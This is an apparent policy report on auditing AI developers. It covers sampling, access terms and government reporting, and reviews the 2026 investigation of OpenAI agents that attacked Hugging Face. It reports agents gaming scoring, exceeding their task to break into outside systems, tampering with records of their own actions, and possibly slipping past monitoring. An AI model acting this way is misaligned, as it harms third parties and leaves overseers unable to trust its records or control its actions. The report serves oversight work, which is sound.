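A large developer has far more transcripts than an auditor can read, so the auditor has to sample them. If a share p of the transcripts shows some problem, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts includes no transcript with the problem is (1 − p)^n.

If a problem affects 1% of transcripts, an auditor who reads 100 at random has a 37% chance of missing it. Reading 300 cuts that chance to 5%. If the problem affects 0.1% of transcripts, the auditor needs to read about 3,000 to get down to 5%. As a rule of thumb, the number needed for a 5% chance of missing the problem is 3 divided by the fraction of transcripts affected.

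By the same rule, an auditor who finds no sign of a problem in 300 random transcripts can say with 95% confidence that it affects fewer than about 1% of all transcripts. In a log of a million, that could still be almost 10,000. Random sampling is nearly useless for finding a single event. If one transcript in the million records a break-in, the auditor would have to read 950,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

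Auditors can find problems more reliably, and with fewer transcripts, by sampling where problems are likely. Suppose agents with internet access produce 2% of transcripts, and half of those transcripts show a particular problem that appears nowhere else. The problem is then in 1% of all transcripts, so a random sample of 300 from the full set would miss it 5% of the time. A random sample of ten from the internet group would miss it only 0.1% of the time. A good audit combines a random sample of everything, which can catch problems nobody expected, with heavier sampling of the riskiest work and keyword searches for particular events.

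These figures assume that the reader notices every problem. If a reader notices only half of them, a problem that appears in 1% of transcripts will be missed 22% of the time in a sample of 300, and the sample must grow to about 600 to bring that chance back to 5%. This matters because auditors increasingly use AI to read for them. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, and Mother Jones quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An auditor can measure how often an AI reader notices problems by planting known ones among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

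The formula fails when the company picks the sample, because it requires every transcript to have the same chance of selection. If 1,000 of Northmere's 100,000 transcripts show a problem and an employee hands over 3,000 clean ones, the formula gives a rate below 0.1%, when the true rate is 1%. A larger sample chosen the same way would not help, because it would still exclude the bad transcripts. Even an honest employee who exports only finished runs, or only runs from the newest model, could leave out the runs that staff stopped because something went wrong.

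The auditor should therefore get a numbered list of all transcripts, take a hash of it, and only then choose which ones to read, using random numbers the company cannot predict. The list could be incomplete, so the auditor should compare it with the computing records. If the listed runs account for only 90% of the computing time agents used, the company has to explain the rest.

### Levels of access

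Sampling covers what a model did in the past, but an auditor needs access to the model itself to learn what it could do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) separates three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. It then defines three access levels.

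At AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access, which means they can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, but get only minimal information about how the company built it. They may find a dangerous capability, but they can't confidently rule one out. At AL2, they have substantial information about the model's development and "grey-box" access, which is a partial view inside the model. They can see, for instance, the probability the model gave to each word it might have written next, which can show that it came close to a dangerous answer even when it didn't give one. At AL3, evaluators have "white-box" access to all the model's internal workings, along with comprehensive information about its development.

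Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They match the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. The match is their own interpretation, and the Commission could set a higher standard.

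How long evaluators have can matter as much as what they can access. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run tests they have already prepared, but they can hardly design new ones to investigate something odd they notice along the way. The taxonomy's longest category is more than 20 working days.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

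The access levels describe how closely an evaluator can examine a model. An evaluator with complete access to a model might still not know whether the company follows its own security policy. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of the company deserves.

| Level | What the audit rests on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
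| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | Best existing practice, proposed as the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public records, and less of the company's word | The company as a whole handles its risks well or badly, though some of this still rests on trust | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
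| AAL-3 | Few assumptions, and checks across systems and working practices | The same with more confidence, although serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a dishonest company | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

AAL-4 is out of reach because an auditor would have to rule out deception. This would require knowing, for example, that the company has no undisclosed computers running other models, which nobody can establish by reading the records the company supplies.

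Officials who receive an audit report should first look for its assurance level. At AAL-1, "We found no sign of sabotage" means little more than that the auditors saw none in the material the company provided. Such a report can still be useful, since most companies are not running an elaborate deception, and an honest company can overlook things that an outsider will notice. But officials who already have reason to distrust a company should not rely on such a report to rule out deception.

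### Keeping the access secure

Companies often cite security as their reason for refusing deeper access. In May 2026 a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published a framework to address this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper drew on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation groups. Google supported the project.

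The framework lists seven risks. An outsider might steal the model, work out how to rebuild its capabilities, tamper with it, or learn to bypass its safeguards. Someone might expose information by accident or steal an evaluator's login, or an account might stay open after the work ends. A matrix rates how severe each risk is for different kinds of access, from sending the model questions to entering the computing infrastructure. The framework also matches the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

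The controls follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and only for as long as they need it. Charnock and colleagues list similar measures from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file a visitor opens, supervised reading rooms and escorts.

The framework is useful mainly because it makes a vague refusal harder to sustain. If Northmere says that letting an auditor read internal messages would be "a security risk", the auditor can ask which of the seven risks it means. If Northmere means accidental exposure, they can agree that the auditor will read the messages on a Northmere computer in a locked room. If Northmere can't name a risk, it probably has another reason for refusing.

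Auditors still need to write their own list of permitted operations into the contract, because the access levels are not defined consistently. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but place fine-tuning (further training of a model on new examples) in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues list it under white-box access. A contract that promised only "AL2 access" could therefore lead to a dispute over whether auditors may fine-tune the model. The taskforce also excluded government regulators from its scope, so officials who make their own visits to a company need separate rules.

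### The promise of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". He was responding to Anthropic, which had promised its own embedded evaluators employee-level access. Neither phrase is precise, because employees' access varies with their jobs. METR was more specific in October, saying that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools.

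METR has since assessed how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its own model development, a question about the whole company. Anthropic gave METR access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI announced its agreements with four groups on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ considerably between groups.

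| Assessor | Subject | Records and access | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Relevant code and data, training results with the model's reasoning and rewards, versions of models saved during training | Six people for four months. Agreed claims, models and periods only. OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run. A wider review of monitoring still needs agreement |
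| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, with raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the team |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions.)

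These terms are better than most outside evaluators had a year earlier. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months far exceed the few days evaluators used to get. Raw reasoning is also valuable evidence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, can raise a dispute with the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will give that committee its unredacted findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which other companies could adapt.

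But the terms do not amount to employee-level access, as Transluce says of its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. She objected that an "employee" without Slack who could talk only to approved colleagues would be an odd sort of employee. Internal messages are especially useful to an auditor because people write them before they know that anyone will ask. A result may be listed as within limits in a final test report, while the messages show that three engineers disagreed.

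The newsletter thezvi also objected that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A government would particularly want to know this, because it can test a released model itself but cannot watch a company make decisions. The newsletter noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under an accord with the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge.

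OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Starting with a pilot is fair, and Transluce and OpenAI have already agreed that a longer assessment with broader access should follow in early 2027. But OpenAI's chief executive chose the words of the pledge himself, so the lack of an industry standard does not explain why the pilot falls short of it.

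In early December the disagreement became public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), he said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and to staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

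Both accounts could be accurate. The records that Chen lists are substantial and directly relevant to whether training rewarded subversion. They help little with Apollo's question about internal use, because a model can behave well in training and badly when an employee gives it a real task. California sued OpenAI around the time of the November announcement, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. A review of one training run would miss any incidents that happened outside it. Apollo's work has two stages, so OpenAI may intend to provide the other records later.

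Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Officials could still learn something from such a report if Apollo explained which records it lacked. For now, outsiders can't judge the dispute, because neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused. If Apollo kept a public log of its requests, as Transluce plans to do, readers could at least see the limits of its access.

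### Talking to staff

Interviews can reveal information that nobody wrote down. Von Arx says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and an engineer who knows the system can save an auditor weeks by naming the right log file. But interviews are also the part of an audit that a company can control most easily. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest candidates. Both sides must keep a record of formal conversations.

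An approved list of staff to interview keeps auditors away from unrelated secrets and ensures that they meet people who know the subject. But like a sample of transcripts picked by the company, it can leave out evidence of a fault. Suppose 3 of the 40 people on a team know of a serious fault. An auditor who interviews 10 people chosen at random has a 59% chance of meeting at least one of the three, and with 20 interviews the chance rises to 88%. If the company's list leaves out those three, the chance is zero however many people on the list the auditor interviews.

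Even employees on the list may keep quiet if they fear for their jobs. On 9 October, OpenAI announced the dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had been closely involved with METR's review of the Hugging Face incident. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said that an investigation had found policy violations, and denied any link to safety concerns.

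The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. When OpenAI announced the November agreements, all three objected that the terms made it easy to hide things from assessors. Balesni recalled asking colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?" as auditors negotiated for small improvements in access.

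Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the evidence that would settle it is confidential. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even if that person is working with an auditor. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, an engineer who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake.

Companies can reduce this uncertainty by publishing a rule, before the audit starts, on what employees may tell the auditor and how. The simplest rule would let employees answer any question within the agreed scope, in person or on a company device, except on a short list of subjects, such as passwords and customers' names, which they must refer to a manager. The auditor should choose most interviewees at random from the staff directory, so that an interview doesn't mark anyone out as a critic. The auditor should also meet them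 without a manager present and combine their answers in the report. In a team of four, combining answers will not hide who said what, so the auditor should look for a document that shows the same thing and cite that instead.

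## What outside reviewers with inside access found and missed in 2026

At the end of July 2026, two teams of outside reviewers were working inside OpenAI. One was investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month, and the other was looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors such agents. METR and Redwood Research supplied people to both. In May, METR had also published an assessment of the risk from agents used inside four companies. All three reviews gave outsiders access to far more information than companies normally publish, but the companies still decided much of what the reviewers could see or say afterwards.

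### The Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

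The reviewers agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July, the day of their first visit. Six were about which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. This was worth asking, although the answer could also shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's models. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned remedies were adequate.

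In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring instead. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

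Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Hugging Face could tell from its own logs what the agents had done to its systems, but it would have needed OpenAI's transcripts to tell that the agents knew they were breaking the rules.

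### How the later visits changed the findings

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the reviewers back twice, and the data grew each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message data | What the reviewers could conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
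| 5 and 6 August | The same set of about 285 | The same 1.2 million entries | The main types of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how well they had coordinated |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 in total | The same 1.2 million entries | The order of events, the agents' joint projects and their tampering with records |

(The 1.2 million entries make up only about 70,000 messages and files because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces.)

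The 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. The reviewers discovered this by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the reviewers found the transcripts for only three of these. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

OpenAI had built the first set by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search for break-in steps will miss many of the agents that planned, advised or recruited, though nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to hide anything. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. The reviewers repeated their check and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. They estimate that the final set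 covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The wider data changed both the findings and the confidence in them. The reviewers didn't learn until the third visit that some agents had altered the record of their own actions, which an earlier search for deception had missed completely. A new search found clear evidence in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, all in what looked like small tests. The reviewers think the true share is somewhat higher, because the new search also missed cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. They can't rule out subtler tampering that left no trace.

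The report could easily have been published without these findings. On 3 August, the reviewers let OpenAI choose between supplying much broader data and publishing sooner with a clear statement of what was missing. OpenAI chose to publish sooner because collecting everything would take a long time. To its credit, it later collected most of the data anyway. If it had stopped after the second visit, the report would have been honest but would have omitted the agents' tampering with transcripts, and a government might have gone on treating such transcripts as reliable.

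### What the dates and the redactions left out

OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day. The transcripts support the end date, but the reviewers had no mandate to check the start date.

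These dates excluded two things that OpenAI described at the Black Hat security conference. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and after 13 July they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. A government would want to know about both. If agents had behaved this way for two months, the attack looks more like the result of a failure to act on a warning than an accident of one test.

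The end date also weakened the evidence from inside the period. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had enough control of the system holding it that they could have deleted messages fairly easily. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the record in any way that mattered, but they had no transcripts from the week before the copy to check this. Investigators should therefore ask for records up to the day the evidence was copied, even if the incident ended earlier.

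The agreement let the reviewers describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI went through the drafts in four rounds. It also commented on matters beyond confidentiality, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they mark in the text. One marked gap concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model in the attack, which a regulator would probably ask about.

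OpenAI also allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report contained more than 100. The reviewers paraphrased some of the rest and marked the places where they weren't sure what the agent had meant. OpenAI cited intellectual property. A company can reasonably worry about rivals training on its models' reasoning, but another seventy short passages probably wouldn't have helped a rival much. Readers would have benefited from the original wording, because a paraphrase removes ambiguities that may be the point in dispute, such as whether an agent was planning a deception or only considering one.

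OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day, 26 August. The reviewers had not seen that account beforehand or agreed to check it, so they did not vouch for any of it in their report.

### AI agents as investigators

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person would need more than 30 years of full-time reading to finish 1,300 of them. The reviewers therefore used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model.

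These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to check. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless label, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

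The reviewers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they think they might have missed it if it had. This matters more here than in most research because the model was helping to judge the conduct of its own copies. Using a different developer's model would have removed this conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let its transcripts reach a competitor's software or install that software on its own machines. Having people read a random sample in full would also help, at least by measuring how often the AI readers make mistakes.

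The reviewers could not have done the work in six days without AI. They also depended on OpenAI for speed, and at their request the company raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. They never had direct access to its databases and could not question the main model, which OpenAI said it had shut down and closed to its own researchers too. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found open and helpful.

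The findings based on counting and tracing are the most solid, because the reviewers or OpenAI checked several of them by a second method. The table of the agents' motives is much weaker. It lists 97 of 100 agents as interested in the scoring system, but AI assigned the labels and the reviewers had no time to inspect them carefully. An official using the report should rely on the counting and tracing findings and treat the motives table as a lead to investigate.

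### The monitoring pilot at OpenAI

The other team had a narrower job with deeper access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week pilot review of OpenAI's agent monitoring that ended on 11 August. The two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood, wanted to know how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether agents could in principle disable or evade it. They could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and the monitoring model's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They worked under escort on OpenAI's devices.

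The reviewers found several new weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring. The details are in a private 61-page report, which went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

The exercise mainly showed what agents could have done. For at least one weakness, the reviewers could not check whether any agent had exploited it (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but they have not tested the fixes. A return visit of a few days could settle whether the fixes work. Until then, the claim that the system is now sound rests on OpenAI's word.

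The public summary, which appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the exercise ended, is deliberately general. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying CNBC, reports that the reviewers said the pilot was never meant to give the public a full view of the monitoring. They could not reveal redactions on their own authority, though Constantin reports that METR did say OpenAI had withheld the details of one exploit. That redaction was plainly right, but readers can't tell whether there were others that were harder to justify. According to CNA, the reviewers said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

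METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year. One staff member spent three weeks testing some of the company's monitoring and security systems. METR sent Anthropic a 26-page report and let some of its own staff read a redacted version (METR, 2026). In May it published more detailed findings as part of its assessment of four companies. Publishing in two steps gives a company time to repair its defences before the public gets a fuller account. The reviewers in the OpenAI pilot agreed to publish only the summary.

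The terms OpenAI gave METR varied considerably within a few months, and did not steadily improve as the two sides gained experience working together. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. In August, OpenAI could redact the Hugging Face report but worked with the reviewers on wording to show where it had done so. In October, the reviewers could publish a summary but could not independently disclose redactions.

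The difference is partly due to subject matter. A past attack is fairly safe to describe publicly once everyone has fixed the vulnerabilities it used, but describing a monitoring system in daily use would help any agent or person trying to evade it. The more closely reviewers examine a company's defences, the less they can tell the public, and the more it matters whether someone outside the company can read the full version in confidence.

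Neither review set out to explain why OpenAI's defences had not stopped several hundred agents from attacking another company for days, though an investigator free to choose the questions would probably have started with that one. The Hugging Face team had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, and the monitoring team looked at what agents might do in principle.

### The Frontier Risk Report and silent withdrawal

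METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and concerned "rogue deployments", which are groups of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could reveal, and METR wrote a public report on the industry as a whole.

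METR judged that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. In the Hugging Face attack two months later, hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, which partly supports METR's warning. The attack was not quite a rogue deployment, since the agents were running in a test that OpenAI had started.

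Governments could copy two features of this process. The process examines a company over a period of time rather than a model before its release, so it can cover systems that the company never sells. METR also plans to repeat it, tentatively in late 2026, which would let readers see whether the risk is growing.

The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the final text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made only small changes in response. This was an improvement on the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the companies still controlled the confidential facts behind the text. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

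Any company could also leave at any time before it approved the use of its information, and nobody would announce that it had left. METR offered this option to get companies to join. Joining carried almost no risk, because a company that disliked its private report could withdraw.

Companies with the worst results have the most reason to withdraw. Suppose six companies join such an exercise, and two leave after receiving alarming private reports. The public report then describes four companies with moderate risks. It is accurate about those four, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a picture of the industry. METR's report names four participants, and outsiders can't tell whether a fifth started and withdrew.

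A company could keep most of the benefit under a stricter rule. It could leave silently before receiving its private report, but if it left afterward, METR could disclose the departure without giving the findings. Companies could still try the process and pull out if it became too intrusive. They would lose only the ability to see the result before deciding whether anyone should know it exists. Some would probably refuse to join on these terms, which is a reason for METR to have started with the weaker rule but also not to keep it for long.

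### What companies, the public and governments received

| Review | The company | The public | Governments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face investigation | Successive drafts, with more than 100 raw excerpts of reasoning | A report of more than 70 pages, with up to thirty raw excerpts | The public report and testimony to the US Senate. No record of a fuller version |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | A 61-page report | A general summary | No record of anything beyond the summary |
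| Frontier Risk Report | A private report on itself and a week's notice of the public text | One report on all four companies | No record of anything beyond the public report |

METR's *Updates* lists 30 September written testimony to the Senate from its president, Chris Painter, on the Hugging Face incident and similar patterns across the industry. METR has published the testimony, so it was not a way to give the Senate what OpenAI had redacted.

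The empty entries do not prove that governments received nothing more. OpenAI may have sent the 61 pages to the US or British testing institutes, and a confidential channel that works leaves little public trace. The European Commission could try to demand the report under its new powers. But no public record shows that any official has read it, or that the agreements allowed METR and Redwood to send it to one.

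A government copy of the full report would probably be most useful for the monitoring pilot. Other developers run similar systems, and a weakness in one may well exist in another. OpenAI has no duty to warn its rivals, and the reviewers may not be free to. An official with the full report could ask other companies whether they had checked for the same problems, without revealing what prompted the question. For the Hugging Face attack, a government can learn much from the public version and would need the full one mainly to learn how OpenAI had trained the model.

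### How relationships affected the reviewers' judgement

METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the four-company assessment and smaller decisions. It offered companies the option to withdraw silently, and it challenged redactions only when it thought them important enough. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor central to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Wijk and colleagues similarly acknowledge worrying that a harsh Hugging Face report might lead other developers never to invite outsiders in after an incident. This worry influenced how they drafted the report and negotiated redactions.

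Both reports add that the reviewers stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on METR's summary was less reassured, and wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Money would not fix this, because METR can't do this work if companies stop letting it in. It can already afford to turn down a company's fee, since by August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

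In METR's favour, its access produced evidence that no outsider had seen before. No regulator had clear authority to demand OpenAI's transcripts in July, and without METR's access to them the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked another company. The reviewers were also willing to report findings that reflected badly on OpenAI, including that the agents knew they were out of bounds, carried on, and tampered with their own records.

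The worry about discouraging other companies is also reasonable. If the first developer to open its records suffers more than those that keep them closed, the others will keep theirs closed too. A careful reviewer would drop a weak, minor claim about anyone, but readers can't check whether METR was equally strict with weak claims that made a company look good.

On balance, the bargain seems to have been worth making, at least for a first attempt. The pressure METR describes is more likely to have caused omissions from the reports than false statements in them. An official can therefore give considerable weight to the statements in the reports, but can take almost no reassurance from what is missing. The reports are good enough for learning how agents misbehave, but they would be a poor basis for deciding that a company is safe, because that decision depends on nothing important having been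 left out.

The lack of comparisons between the companies is the most serious omission for a government. METR had seen the internal models and monitoring arrangements of four competitors in the same month, which perhaps no official anywhere had done. An agency with a small staff would want to know which of the four to visit first. METR may well have a view, but it would probably need the companies' permission to share the evidence behind it.

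## Getting an auditor's findings to the government

METR and Redwood Research sent OpenAI 61 pages on the weaknesses in its monitoring, and nothing required anyone to send a copy to a government. An auditor hired by a company normally owes its report to that company, so officials see it only if a law or contract requires someone to send it. An exception in the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) lets the auditor warn officials, but doesn't ensure that they get the whole report. Companies' reporting duties mostly cover incidents and their own view of the risks, not an outsider's criticism of their safeguards.

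### Four reporting arrangements

Suppose an auditor at Northmere, the fictional developer, discovers that the model N4 has left its supposedly closed test network and reached the login page of a real water utility. Whether and when CISA hears about this depends on how the audit is set up.

| Arrangement | Who controls redactions | What happens to Tuesday's finding | Can officials question the auditor or see the evidence? |
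| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company forwards the report | The company, within any limits the law sets | Northmere decides whether and when to tell CISA | Only if the contract or a law allows it |
| The auditor sends the same report to both | Nobody redacts the officials' copy. The company may redact the public one | CISA hears at once if the auditor has a duty to send urgent warnings. Otherwise it waits for the report | They can usually question the auditor, but much of the evidence may still be at Northmere |
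| The government appoints or approves the auditor | Mostly the government | The auditor tells the officials who ordered the work | Yes, as far as the law behind the appointment allows |
| Officials join the examination | The government | Officials learn of it the same day | They see the evidence themselves |

Forwarding is the cheapest arrangement, and it works well if the company is honest and the matter isn't urgent. Its main weakness is that the company can choose what to forward. Northmere could hire two auditors and send CISA only the more favorable report. Officials could notice a missing report if companies had to tell them when an audit starts, who is doing it and what it covers.

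If the auditor sends the report to both Northmere and the government, Northmere can't edit the final version, but it can still argue over the draft. Officials should therefore be able to ask what changed between the draft and the final report. Engineers may also say less to an auditor whose notes could end up with a regulator.

A government that appoints the auditor can also decide what the auditor investigates. This is valuable because the companies set or limited the questions in the 2026 reviews at OpenAI. But officials have to know enough to ask good questions, and they may have motives of their own. An administration could pick a hostile auditor for a developer it is in a dispute with, or a friendly one for a developer whose model it wants to buy. Publishing a list of qualified auditors and choosing at random among those without conflicts of interest would make this harder.

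Officials who take part in the examination can follow up an odd log entry immediately instead of waiting for a written report. This requires far more staff, and the officials may grow too close to the company.

Three older inspection systems show how these arrangements perform over many years.

### Skilled-person reviews of British financial firms

Under section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, regulators can order a review of a financial firm by a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator can approve the firm's choice of reviewer or, since April 2013, appoint one itself. The firm pays in both cases, but this is less of a problem than in AI audits because the regulator decides what the review covers and whether the reviewer is acceptable.

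When a firm hires the reviewer, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires the contract to let the reviewer speak to the FCA and to waive any duty of confidentiality that would prevent this. Anyone who has provided services to the firm on the matter under review must give the reviewer reasonable help, and the FCA can ask a court to enforce this requirement.

In January 2014 the FCA ordered a review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had treated struggling small businesses in its Global Restructuring Group. The consulting firm Promontory delivered its report in September 2016 and found widespread inappropriate treatment. Two months later RBS set up a complaints process and said it expected to pay about £400 million, including refunds of fees. A 32-month review can establish what happened to past customers, but it would be too slow to warn the government about an AI model that its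 developer replaces within the year.

The FCA published summaries of the RBS report but withheld the full text, citing legal limits on what it could disclose. The House of Commons Treasury Committee published the full text in February 2018. That July the FCA concluded that it could not discipline the bank for the misconduct the reviewer had found, largely because the lending was outside its remit.

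Officials put too much trust in the good result of an earlier review that they had chosen to order. In 2004 the FCA's predecessor had the accounting firm PwC examine risk management at the bank HBOS, and the report was broadly favourable. HBOS had to be rescued in 2008. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the regulator had relied too much on reports by third parties whose interests differed from its own.

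### Resident examiners in American banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners at the largest banks all year. By law, these examiners can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can show them confidential legal advice without losing the right to keep it from everyone else. AI developers have no such protection when they show legal advice to an auditor they have hired, so they have a reason to withhold it.

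About 65 OCC examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when its Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, a case known as the London Whale. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that the investment office had tripled the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The bank left important data out of its routine reports, and the OCC did not press for it. Examiners learned how serious the problem was only after newspapers wrote about the trades in April.

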